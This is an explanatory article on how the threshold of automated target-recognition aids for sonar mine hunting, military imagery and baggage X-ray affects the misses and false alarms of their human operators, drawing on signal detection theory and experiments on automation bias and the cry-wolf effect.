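# How an automated target-recognition aid's threshold changes what its human operators miss and what they wrongly accept

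## What a target-recognition aid does and what its threshold controls

A target-recognition aid is a computer system that searches sensor data for a particular kind of object, such as a mine on the seabed, a tank at the edge of a wood or a gun in a suitcase. It marks the likely ones for a person, who makes the final decision. Armed forces have worked on these systems for decades, usually under the name automatic target recognition (ATR), and recent airport X-ray machines include similar systems.

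A target-recognition aid gives each object or image a score and flags those that score above a threshold. A low threshold makes the aid miss few targets but flag many harmless objects, and raising it reduces these false alarms but increases misses. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing which errors the aid will make. The operator's errors are separate, because operators react to the flags they see and to long stretches without any.

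### From sensor data to a flag

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the usual steps for processing military images. The software first removes noise, stabilizes the image and corrects dead pixels. It then looks for regions of interest, which move or stand out from their surroundings, and extracts features from each (shape, spectrum, change over time). Finally, it compares those features with templates or stored models of targets. Some systems also distinguish wheeled from tracked vehicles, trucks from tanks, or one model of tank from another. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* divides the process into two parts, a prescreener that nominates candidates and a classifier that rejects clutter, meaning harmless objects that resemble targets.

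The last step in this chain before any decision is to give each object a number that measures only how target-like it is. The threshold turns that number into a decision. An object above the threshold is reported to the operator, often as a box drawn on the image, while an object just below it usually does not appear on the screen. A mark that shows where on the image the aid has detected a target is called a cue. Some aids give only a decision about the whole image and leave the operator to find the target's location.

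To choose the threshold, engineers run the algorithm on images in which they already know where the targets are. In Ratches's account, they sort the detections from most to least confident and work down the list, scoring each as a true detection or a false alarm. Both counts rise as they go. They then set the threshold where the rates of true detections and false alarms suit the mission.

The same threshold may produce different rates over different ground. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that a threshold on an operational system may not deliver its specified performance on new data, and Ratches calls this dependence on target, scene and background the bane of the technology. False alarms also have to be counted carefully. Engineers count them per image frame, per square kilometre or per square degree of view, and in video a single rock can produce thirty a second. Counting by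 image, where each image either contains a target or does not, avoids most of these problems.

### Why a person makes the decision

Mine hunting at sea shows the case for an aid most clearly. Ships and autonomous underwater vehicles record the seabed with high-frequency sonar, and they record far more of it than an operator can comfortably read. The images are sharp, yet many objects on the seabed are the size of a mine and look like one. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe how the aid highlights mine-like objects for the operator to examine. They add that such aids typically run at a low threshold, because a missed mine costs so much more than a wasted look. (The actual settings of naval systems are not public.)

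The main argument for using an aid with infrared and radar imagery is speed. Ratches judged in 2011 that people were still much better than algorithms at telling targets from background, but too slow to engage them effectively. Adding an aid could cut the time to find a target by about a factor of ten. His comparison of human and machine skill is now fifteen years old and may well not hold for current algorithms, but his point that a crew gives away its position by firing at a false target still holds.

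A second look from a person is also useful because the aid and the operator often work from different data. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of an aid that receives 14-bit images at 120 frames per second while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. The two can therefore make different mistakes, and one can catch some of the other's.

At an airport checkpoint, the screener decides whether a bag is harmless or needs a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) report in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* that the newest machines draw a red rectangle around a possible threat. If the screener accepts a false alarm, the secondary search causes a delay but can correct the mistake, whereas a bag the screener judges harmless gets no further search.

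### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory supplies the vocabulary for all of this. If an image contains a target, a flag is a hit and silence is a miss. If it contains none, a flag is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Two rates describe the detector's performance:

- hit rate H = hits ÷ images with a target
- false-alarm rate F = false alarms ÷ images without a target

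The miss rate is then 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. A false-alarm rate of 12% means that the aid flags 12% of the harmless images. It doesn't determine what share of the flags are false, which can be 13% or 94%, as the example below shows.

The theory treats each image as producing some amount of evidence on a single scale. Harmless images produce amounts that scatter around a low average, and images with targets produce amounts that scatter around a higher one. The two bell curves overlap, so any cutoff on the scale lets some harmless images through and shuts some targets out. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of their standard deviation:

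d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the detector cannot tell targets from non-targets.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an example with d' = 2, where harmless cases average 0, targets average 2, and the cutoff is 0.5. The detector then gets 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Raising the cutoff to 1.0 gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and raising it to 1.5 gives 69% and 7%. The detector's ability to tell targets from harmless cases stays the same, with d' = 2 at every cutoff.

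A low cutoff is liberal: the detector flags readily. A high one is conservative. The measure c puts a number on this,

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

with negative values for liberal settings, positive values for conservative ones and 0 where the detector leans neither way. The formulas apply equally to machines and people, and much of the literature says "criterion" for both. To keep the two apart, "threshold" will mean the aid's cutoff, and "criterion" the amount of evidence that the human operator requires before saying "target".

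The distinction proved useful in radiology. A 1949 presidential address to the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. Stanislaw and Todorov write that this happened partly because the radiologists had different criteria. The remedy was to read every image once with a liberal criterion and then reread the positive ones with a conservative criterion. Pairing a low-threshold aid with a careful operator follows much the same plan, with a machine doing the first reading.

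The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, plots an aid's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the aid to a different point on its curve, but raising the curve requires a better sensor or algorithm.

De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, simulated helicopter crews working with two aids, each at two thresholds. One aid used an infrared sensor alone and the other combined infrared with radar. For the infrared aid, raising the probability of detecting a target from 0.6 to 0.9 increased false alarms from 3.6 to 19.8 per scan. With six targets in view, that is 1.8 more detections and 16.2 more false alarms. The combined aid was more sensitive, and the same increase in detection raised its false alarms from 0.6 to 4.5 per scan. De Maio and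 Becker chose these rates as representative inputs to their simulation and did not measure them on working equipment, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the trade-off.

d' is independent of the cutoff only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test it. The area under the ROC curve, a common alternative, averages over every possible threshold, so it does not show how the aid performs at the threshold in use. Two ROC curves with quite different shapes can also enclose the same area.

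### One aid at two settings

In a mine-detection experiment, Knocton and colleagues showed people sonar images, half of which contained a mine, and used two settings of the aid. At setting A, the more conservative, the aid flagged 39 of 50 images with a mine and 6 of 50 without. At setting B, the more liberal, it flagged 45 of 50 images with a mine and 12 of 50 without.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
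| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 78% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 22% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 24% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| Bias c | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| Correct verdicts, half the images with a target | 83% | 83% |

Both columns show a sensitivity of about 2 and 83% correct verdicts, but B misses fewer than half as many mines as A and raises twice as many false alarms. The percentage correct is the same because half the images contain targets, so B's 12-point gain in hits exactly offsets its 12-point rise in false alarms. A buyer who asked only how accurate the aid was might therefore suppose that the choice of setting hardly mattered.

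The 75% reliability of the aid in Chavaillaz and colleagues' baggage experiment is another accuracy figure that doesn't show which errors an aid makes. Their aid never failed to report a bag with a weapon in it. All of its errors were false alarms or miscues, in which the bag contained a weapon but the red frame marked another object. A different aid could be right on 75% of bags by missing half the weapons and never raising a false alarm, and the screener would need to handle it very differently.

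An operator looking at a flag needs a figure that neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate supplies: the chance that this flag marks a real target. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Its counterpart for silence, the negative predictive value or NPV, is the chance that an unflagged image is in fact free of targets. Both depend on the prevalence p, the share of images that contain a target:

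PPV = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

At a prevalence of 50%, setting A has a PPV of 87% (39 of its 45 flags are mines) and an NPV of 80%. Setting B has a PPV of 79% and an NPV of 88%. An operator therefore has reason to trust a flag somewhat more under A, and the absence of a flag more under B. Under both settings, an operator who always followed the aid would be right about four times out of five or better.

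### The same two settings when targets are rare

Half the images in a laboratory test may contain a target, but targets are seldom that common in real searches. Chavaillaz and colleagues list low prevalence among the main difficulties of baggage screening. Suppose an operator has 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a target. This prevalence of 1% is only illustrative, and many real searches will have a lower one. The aid is unchanged, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before.

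| In 10,000 images with 100 targets | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 78 | 90 |
| Misses | 22 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,188 | 2,376 |
| Correct rejections | 8,712 | 7,524 |
| Total flags | 1,266 | 2,466 |
| PPV | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| NPV | 99.75% | 99.87% |
| Correct verdicts | 87.9% | 76.1% |

Flags under setting A, which were right 87% of the time, are now right 6% of the time, and those under B are right less than 4% of the time. The operator meets about 15 false alarms for every true one with A and about 26 with B. The drop is due entirely to the high proportion of harmless images. Setting A wrongly flags 12% of the 9,900 harmless images, which produces 1,188 false alarms.

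A flag multiplies the odds that a target is present by H ÷ F, which is 6.5 for setting A and 3.75 for setting B. At setting A, a flag raises even odds to 6.5 to 1, which is a strong case, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to about 1 to 15. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, and the operator should take it just as seriously as a reason to look. When the starting odds are that low, though, a flag is far from enough to conclude that a target is present.

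Lower prevalence also increases the number of false alarms added for each extra target found. Going from A to B finds 12 more targets and adds 1,188 false alarms, or 99 for each extra target, compared with one for each at 50% prevalence. Whether 99 is too many depends on how much harm a missed target and a wasted look each do, and a formula combines those harms with prevalence.

The 83% figure no longer holds. Setting A now gives correct verdicts on 88% of the images and setting B on 76%, which makes A look clearly better, although B still finds more targets. Percentage correct can be even more misleading, because an aid that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of these images and find no targets.

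Researchers often classify aids as miss-prone or false-alarm-prone, according to their most common error, but the rarity of targets can change which error is more common. In the balanced test, setting A was miss-prone, with 11 misses to 6 false alarms. At 1% prevalence, the same setting produces 54 false alarms for every miss. A setting classified as miss-prone in an experiment with targets in half the images can therefore produce mostly false alarms in the field, where targets are rare.

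A high NPV also doesn't justify ignoring all unflagged images. At setting A the NPV is 99.75%, so an operator could skip any single unflagged image with little risk. But a random image already had a 99% chance of containing no target before the aid examined it, and the remaining 0.25% of the 8,734 unflagged images amounts to 22 of the 100 targets.

### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two ways an operator can respond to warning systems in general, and they are worth measuring separately for a target-recognition aid.

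- Compliance is acting on the aid's alarm.
- Reliance is treating the aid's silence as a sign that nothing is there.

Compliance and reliance describe what people do without specifying why. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, consider this their main advantage, because trust is hard to measure and does not map neatly onto behaviour. An experimenter can count both behaviours directly. Chavaillaz and colleagues measured compliance as the share of the aid's alarms to which the screener answered "Bag not OK", and reliance as the share of its "no target" results to which the screener answered "Bag OK".

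High compliance can be reasonable. With setting A and targets in half the images, an operator with no other information would do well to accept every flag. The mistake is to give an aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe it as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgement even when better, contradictory information is available. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, for instance by accepting one of setting B's 2,376 false alarms. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert, for instance by passing over one of setting A's 22 missed targets.

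One such error does not prove bias, because an operator who weighs a flag correctly will still sometimes be wrong when the aid is. To show bias, a researcher has to show that people follow the aid more than its record justifies, or that they make errors with it that they would not have made alone. Complacency, a related term, means poor monitoring of an automated system. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Researchers disagree about whether complacency is separate from bias, and Romeo and Conti use the two words interchangeably.

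People can also use an aid's advice too little. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies of alarm systems find this, and person and system together have often been less sensitive than the system alone.

The 78 and the 90 in the table are the aid's hits, so the operator's may be higher or lower. An operator who also searches the unflagged images may find some of the 22 targets that setting A leaves out. At setting B, where 26 flags in 27 are false, an operator may grow tired of false flags and start dismissing flags too readily. If that operator dismissed one true flag in seven and found nothing unaided, the total would be 77. That is fewer than the 78 an operator could find at setting A by accepting every true flag, even though the aid flags 12 more targets at the liberal setting. The table doesn't show which of these things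 operators do, or how the threshold changes it.

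## How an ideal operator would use the aid, and how far real operators fall short

An operator who wants to make as few errors as possible should keep two criteria, a liberal one for images the aid has flagged and a conservative one for images it has not, rather than obey the aid or ignore it. Robinson and Sorkin worked out this rule in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection* (1985), and researchers now often call it the contingent cutoff model. In the same year, Sorkin and Woods's *Systems with Human Monitors* applied signal detection theory to people who monitor factories, flight decks and power plants using alerting systems. With the contingent cutoff model, one can calculate how much a change in the aid's threshold should affect the final decisions, and then compare real operators with that ideal.

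### Two criteria instead of one

If half the images contain a target and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to say "target" whenever a target is more likely than not. The operator has two pieces of evidence, the aid's verdict and a look at the image, and each multiplies the odds that a target is present.

An alarm at setting A, the more conservative of the two settings in the running example, multiplies the odds that a target is present by 6.5. The operator should therefore say "target" unless the image itself counts against one by more than 6.5 to 1. Silence at setting A divides the odds by 4, because 88% of harmless images go unflagged and only 22% of images with a target do. After silence, the operator should say "target" only if the image itself favours one by more than 4 to 1.

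The general rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the operator's evidence is if a target is present than if none is. Let β be the lowest likelihood ratio at which the operator should say "target". With the aid's hit rate H, its false-alarm rate F and the prevalence p,

β after an alarm = K × F ÷ H

β after silence = K × (1 − F) ÷ (1 − H)

K = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

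When half the images contain targets and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, K is 1. K rises as targets become rarer, which makes both criteria stricter, and falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. If only 1% of images contain targets, K is still 1 when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Dividing one β by the other cancels K, so the ratio of the two criteria depends only on the aid. Meyer and Kuchar (2021) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that neither the operator's skill nor the costs affect it. The strict criterion is 26 times the lenient one for setting A and 28.5 times for the more liberal setting B. A worthless aid, which is as likely to flag a harmless image as a target, has a ratio of 1, and the operator should use a single criterion. With a perfect aid the ratio is infinite, and the operator should always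 agree with the aid.

To get from β to the errors the operator will make, place zero on the evidence scale midway between the average for harmless images and the average for targets. The criterion then sits at

criterion = ln β ÷ d'

where d' is the operator's own sensitivity. An operator who finds the task harder has a lower d' and should move further for the same aid.

### The ideal operator at settings A and B

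Take an operator with a d' of 1.5. Working alone, this operator puts the criterion at zero, finds 77% of the targets and wrongly reports 23% of the harmless images. With the aid, the operator's hit rate after each kind of verdict is Φ(d'/2 − criterion) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d'/2 − criterion), where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. The team's rates are averages of these, weighted by how often the aid flags each kind of image:

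team hit rate = H × (operator's hit rate after an alarm) + (1 − H) × (operator's hit rate after silence)

team false-alarm rate = F × (operator's false-alarm rate after an alarm) + (1 − F) × (operator's false-alarm rate after silence)

(The second formula contains a misprint in Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, where the operator's false-alarm rate stands in place of the aid's in the factor 1 − F. A later mathematical supplement, *Online Supplement 1*, has the correct form.)

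| Ideal operator, d' = 1.5 | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion after an alarm | −1.25 | −0.88 |
| Criterion after silence | +0.92 | +1.35 |
| Accepts the aid's true alarms | 98% | 95% |
| Accepts the aid's false alarms | 69% | 55% |
| Finds targets the aid missed | 43% | 27% |
| Wrongly reports unflagged harmless images | 5% | 2% |
| Team hit rate | 86% | 88% |
| Team false-alarm rate | 12% | 15% |

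In 100 images with 50 targets, the aid at setting A flags 39 of the targets, and the operator accepts about 38 of those flags. The operator also finds nearly 5 of the 11 targets that the aid missed, for a total of 43. Of the 50 harmless images, the aid wrongly flags 6. The operator accepts about 4 of these false alarms and adds 2 false reports among the 44 harmless images that the aid left unflagged.

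Moving from A to B raises both the aid's hit rate and its false-alarm rate by 12 points. With an ideal operator, the team's rates rise by only a little over 2 points each, and the share of correct decisions stays at about 87%. The ideal operator offsets most of the change in the aid by making both criteria stricter under B, because an alarm is then weaker evidence of a target and silence is stronger evidence that there is none. Between these two settings, at least, the choice of threshold hardly affects how many errors an ideal operator makes, and moving to B mainly replaces a few misses with false alarms.

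All of this assumes that the aid and the operator err independently, so that the targets the aid misses are no harder for the operator than the ones it finds. If half-buried mines are difficult for both, the operator will find fewer than 43% of the aid's misses. Meyer and Kuchar make the same assumption and say that it probably makes their estimates of the benefit too high.

They also assume that the aid doesn't change the operator's own sensitivity, but it may raise or lower it. They mention hints from a 1995 experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto that people work on a different ROC curve after an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully.

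### How much an alarm can add

Meyer and Kuchar took many pairs of operator and aid sensitivities, gave the operator the ideal criteria in each case, and varied the aid's threshold to find the team's best performance. When the operator and the aid each have a d' of 1, the team's d' reaches about 1.3. With the same operator and an aid whose d' is only 0.5, the team reaches 1.08, barely better than the operator alone. If the aid's d' is 2, the team reaches 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing.

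Their results fit a simple approximation:

team d' ≈ √(d'operator² + d'aid² − 0.3 × d'operator × d'aid)

Without the last term, the formula gives the limit for an ideal operator who receives the aid's full score. Two detectors that each have a d' of 1 would then reach a combined d' of 1.41. The drop to 1.3 comes from the threshold, which reduces the score to a yes or a no. In the running example, the aid alone has a d' of just under 2. The ideal team reaches about 2.2, and with the full score it could reach about 2.5.

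These gains are small, and an operator who gives the aid the wrong weight can lose more than the aid could have added. Meyer and Kuchar modelled trust as the gap between an operator's two criteria divided by the ideal gap. When this ratio is zero, the operator ignores the aid and performs as if alone. When it is very large, the operator just repeats the aid's output. In a range around 1, the operator and aid together perform better than either does alone.

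Overtrusting a weak aid can reduce accuracy far more than ignoring it. The operator with a d' of 1.5 is right on 77% of images alone, and an aid half as sensitive, with a neutral threshold, is right on 65%. By the approximation above, ideal use of that aid would raise the operator's accuracy to about 78%, only about one point better than ignoring it, while copying it would lower accuracy to 65%.

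With a strong aid, the risk is that the operator trusts it too little. An aid three times as sensitive as this operator errs on 1.2% of images. If the operator moves both criteria only half as far as they should, the team errs on 2.3%, almost twice as often as the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar find that this kind of loss does not occur when the operator and the aid are equally sensitive, because ignoring the aid and copying it give the same performance.

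### How people actually do

Bartlett and McCarley measured this with a task that required no visual search. They showed 113 people, all recruited at an Australian university, squares of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was in the majority. The split averaged 52 to 48. A cover story described the squares as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test. The aid was right 93% of the time, with a d' of 3 and no bias towards either colour, and the experimenters told participants how accurate it was. The aid's judgement appeared before each image. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, after practising both, and learned after every image whether the answer was right.

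The aid raised hit rates from 82–83% to 89–90% and lowered false-alarm rates from 13–14% to 8–10%. But the average participant was still correct only 90% or 91% of the time, and would have done better by copying the aid every time.

In pooled data from three experiments, the aid raised d' by 0.54. Ideal use of the two criteria would have raised it by a further 0.69, so participants got less than half of the available gain. Bartlett and McCarley also estimated that participants placed their criteria, on average, at −0.54 after one verdict and +0.60 after the other. The ideal positions were −1.19 and +1.19, so participants shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

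When targets become more common or misses more serious, people adjust their criterion less than they should. Psychologists knew of this habit, called "sluggish beta", long before anyone tested for a similar one in people using aids.

Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference. In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. This could have raised performance above what any yes-or-no aid allows, but people did no better with it. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the number to save effort. *No effect of cue format on automation dependence* reports the same inefficiency when the aid displayed its confidence in other forms, including words.

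To gauge the shortfall, Bartlett and McCarley calculated what several simple strategies would achieve. In the least efficient, a coin toss settles any disagreement between the person and the aid. In a slightly better strategy, known as probability matching, the person defers to the aid in a share of disagreements equal to the aid's reliability, here 93%. People's sensitivity in the dot task fell between these two, closer to probability matching. This gives a designer a rough forecast of what an aid will deliver, but it doesn't show that people were matching probabilities, and their criteria after each verdict didn't fit that strategy at all.

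*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) tested a more realistic search. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, both alone and with a 93%-reliable aid that displayed its verdict as text. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how sure participants could be about the target, and how common targets were. In all three, performance came closest to the level predicted by the coin-toss model, far below performance on the dot task.

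In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people compared faces with a facial recognition system's decision in front of them. They consistently did worse than the system did alone. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the five experiments and found that, in face matching too, performance was closest to the least efficient strategies.

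People seem to use one another's judgement better than they use a machine's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people.

### Better aids, larger shortfalls

Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids led to better decisions, but people came closest to ideal use with the 60% aid. This took little skill, because the ideal way to use an almost worthless aid is to almost ignore it, and people who underuse every aid will come close to the ideal with that one.

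In an experiment with 127 people, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This may be because both conditions call for a larger shift in the criterion. In the formula for the criterion, a more reliable aid moves ln β further from zero, and a harder task lowers d'. Someone whose shifts grow too slowly will therefore fall further below the ideal in both cases.

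An agency that buys a 96% aid to replace an 85% aid will probably see its operators improve, but by less than it would expect from the specifications.

### What the shortfall does to the choice of threshold

Two different habits could explain these results. The operator may shift both criteria too little on every image, or may defer to the aid on some images and ignore it on others. Bartlett and McCarley's data fitted both explanations about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley leaned towards the first, because the second worked only if how often people deferred was spread evenly between never and always.

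In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two habits by having people judge uncertain numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shifted their criteria on some trials and simply deferred to the aid on others.

For anyone setting a threshold, the two habits have different consequences. The table applies each to the running example.

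| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | Setting A | Setting B | Correct at either setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid alone | 78% / 12% | 90% / 24% | 83% |
| Operator alone | 77% / 23% | 77% / 23% | 77% |
| Ideal operator with the aid | 86% / 12% | 88% / 15% | 87% |
| Operator who shifts half as far as the ideal | 85% / 15% | 85% / 15% | 85% |
| Operator who settles disagreements by coin toss | 78% / 17% | 84% / 23% | 80% |

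An operator who shifts half as far as the ideal one makes practically the same errors at both settings, so lowering the aid's threshold to catch more targets would achieve almost nothing. An operator who tosses a coin passes on half of the change, with 6 points more hits and 6 points more false alarms, and does worse than the aid alone at either setting. The results of an operator who mixes the two habits would fall between these.

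These calculations assume that operators underreact equally to a liberal aid and a conservative one. The dot experiments can't show whether they do, because their aid had a neutral threshold.

### Is this the opposite of automation bias?

Automation bias means giving an aid too much weight, and these experiments mostly found people giving it too little. Both findings can be right, but some of the evidence for automation bias is weaker than it looks.

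In 100 images with 50 targets, the aid at setting A is wrong on 17. On those 17 images, the ideal operator would make about 4 errors alone and about 10 with the aid. On the other 83, the aid reduces the operator's errors from about 19 to 3, a benefit that a researcher who looked only at the aid's mistakes would miss. Errors that people make with an aid and would not have made alone are therefore not enough to prove bias, because even a perfectly rational user makes them. A test for bias should compare how often people follow the aid with how often an ideal operator would.

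Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which participants kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system, and did worse than they would have without them. In the same line of research, participants responded too weakly to valid warnings. Both results could occur because people adjust too little to how good an aid is, and so give a bad aid too much weight and a good one too little.

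In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people matching faces also erred in both directions with the same system, overturning some of its correct decisions and failing to correct some of its errors. Those who said they trusted the system gained more from it but also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. Even they did worse on average than the system alone, although nearly half of all participants matched or beat it. Telling operators to trust the aid more might therefore make them more accurate overall but also lead them to accept more of its errors.

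The laboratory tasks may also leave out the conditions in which overuse is most likely. Participants in the dot experiments had only one task and found out after each image whether they had been right. Operators tend to become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. An operator at sea also may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a mine went unreported.

Meyer and Kuchar describe one older experiment that gives a hint of what might happen then. Participants listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. They generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly valid they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still the better guide. An operator who stops looking closely has a lower d', but the contingent cutoff model omits this loss because it treats the operator's sensitivity as fixed.

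## Believing alarms and trusting silence: how false alarms and misses change the operator

The contingent cutoff model describes an operator who examines every image and weighs it against the aid's output. Operators with other work to do can't always examine everything, and the aid's record affects both how much they look and what they decide. If the aid's alarms are often false, operators may be slow to stop their other work when one sounds. If it often misses targets, they may keep checking the images themselves and neglect that work.

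### What false alarms and misses should do

Under Meyer's distinction, an operator's belief in alarms (compliance) should depend on the PPV, and trust in silence (reliance) on the NPV. False alarms mainly lower the PPV and misses mainly lower the NPV, so false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Moving from setting A to the more liberal setting B lowers the PPV and raises the NPV, so it should slightly reduce compliance and slightly increase reliance.

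Compliance is easy to observe because the operator either acts on an alarm or doesn't, and the response can be timed. Reliance is harder to observe because it consists of doing nothing. Researchers therefore often give people a second task, reasoning that someone who trusts the aid's silence will leave the sensor data alone and do better at the other work. Wickens and Colcombe point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that a low threshold can improve performance on the second task, because the aid misses less and the operator has less reason to keep watch, but can also worsen it, because more alarms mean more interruptions. Earlier experiments had not clearly shown which effect is larger.

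### The cry-wolf effect

An operator who has had many false alarms may respond to the next alarm late or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after a book by Breznitz from the 1980s. A late response can be sensible if the operator uses the time to check the alarm, but a busy operator may not check it in time.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to measure the delay. Their 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched its camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no aid for the gauges, and another had audio alerts that were always right. Two more groups had alerts that the researchers described as 60% reliable. One aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses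 and one false alarm.

When an alert sounded while pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the perfect aid or the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges after about 4 seconds. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, almost as long as the 19 seconds pilots with no aid took after a failure began. The researchers estimated that the false-alarm-prone group then spent about 7 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group checking before responding. In these busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid detected 42% of failures, compared with 58% for those with the miss-prone aid and 92% for those with no aid.

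The miss-prone aid had the effect on reliance that Meyer's theory predicts. In quiet periods its users spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no aid and 6% for those with the perfect aid. They also found fewer of the camouflaged objects, although this difference could be due to chance. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges 11% of the time, about as much as pilots with no aid, even though their aid missed only one failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms made these pilots distrust the aid in general.

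Whether operators ignore alarms or only respond late depends on whether they can check them. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When few alarms were true and participants could not check them, they left many unanswered. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. Adding to their other work made them ignore alarms again. Operators with a sonar or X-ray image on the screen can normally check a flag, so they are most likely to ignore one outright when they are overloaded.

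### A test with two extreme aids

The drone experiment had only four errors per pilot, so it could provide only weak evidence that false alarms also reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while they watched a gauge lower on the same screen. A bar on the gauge showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, and the students had to work out in their heads whether the total had left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which changed on every trial. Each of the 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range in half of them, and this counted as a system failure. At the end of each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

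One group had no aid. The other groups heard a synthesized voice whenever their aid detected a failure. One aid was always right. The other two were each right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%), and each made only one kind of error. The experimenters told the students which kind to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid's hits and misses | – | 40 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 8 and 32 |
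| Aid's false alarms and correct rejections | – | 0 and 40 | 32 and 8 | 0 and 40 |
| Students' d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
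| Misses shared | – | – | – | 5% |

Students who used the false-alarm-prone aid were clearly less sensitive than those with no aid, and also less sensitive than those with the miss-prone aid. The miss-prone and unaided groups did not differ reliably. Even the perfect aid improved sensitivity only slightly, too little to rule out chance, because its users rejected 4% of its alarms and 7% of its silences.

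An average student with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms and did not report 3 of the 40 failures, although the aid had announced all 40. With the miss-prone aid, the average student found about 38 of the 40 failures, including 30 without any help, but also reported about 7 failures that hadn't happened, although this aid never raised a false alarm.

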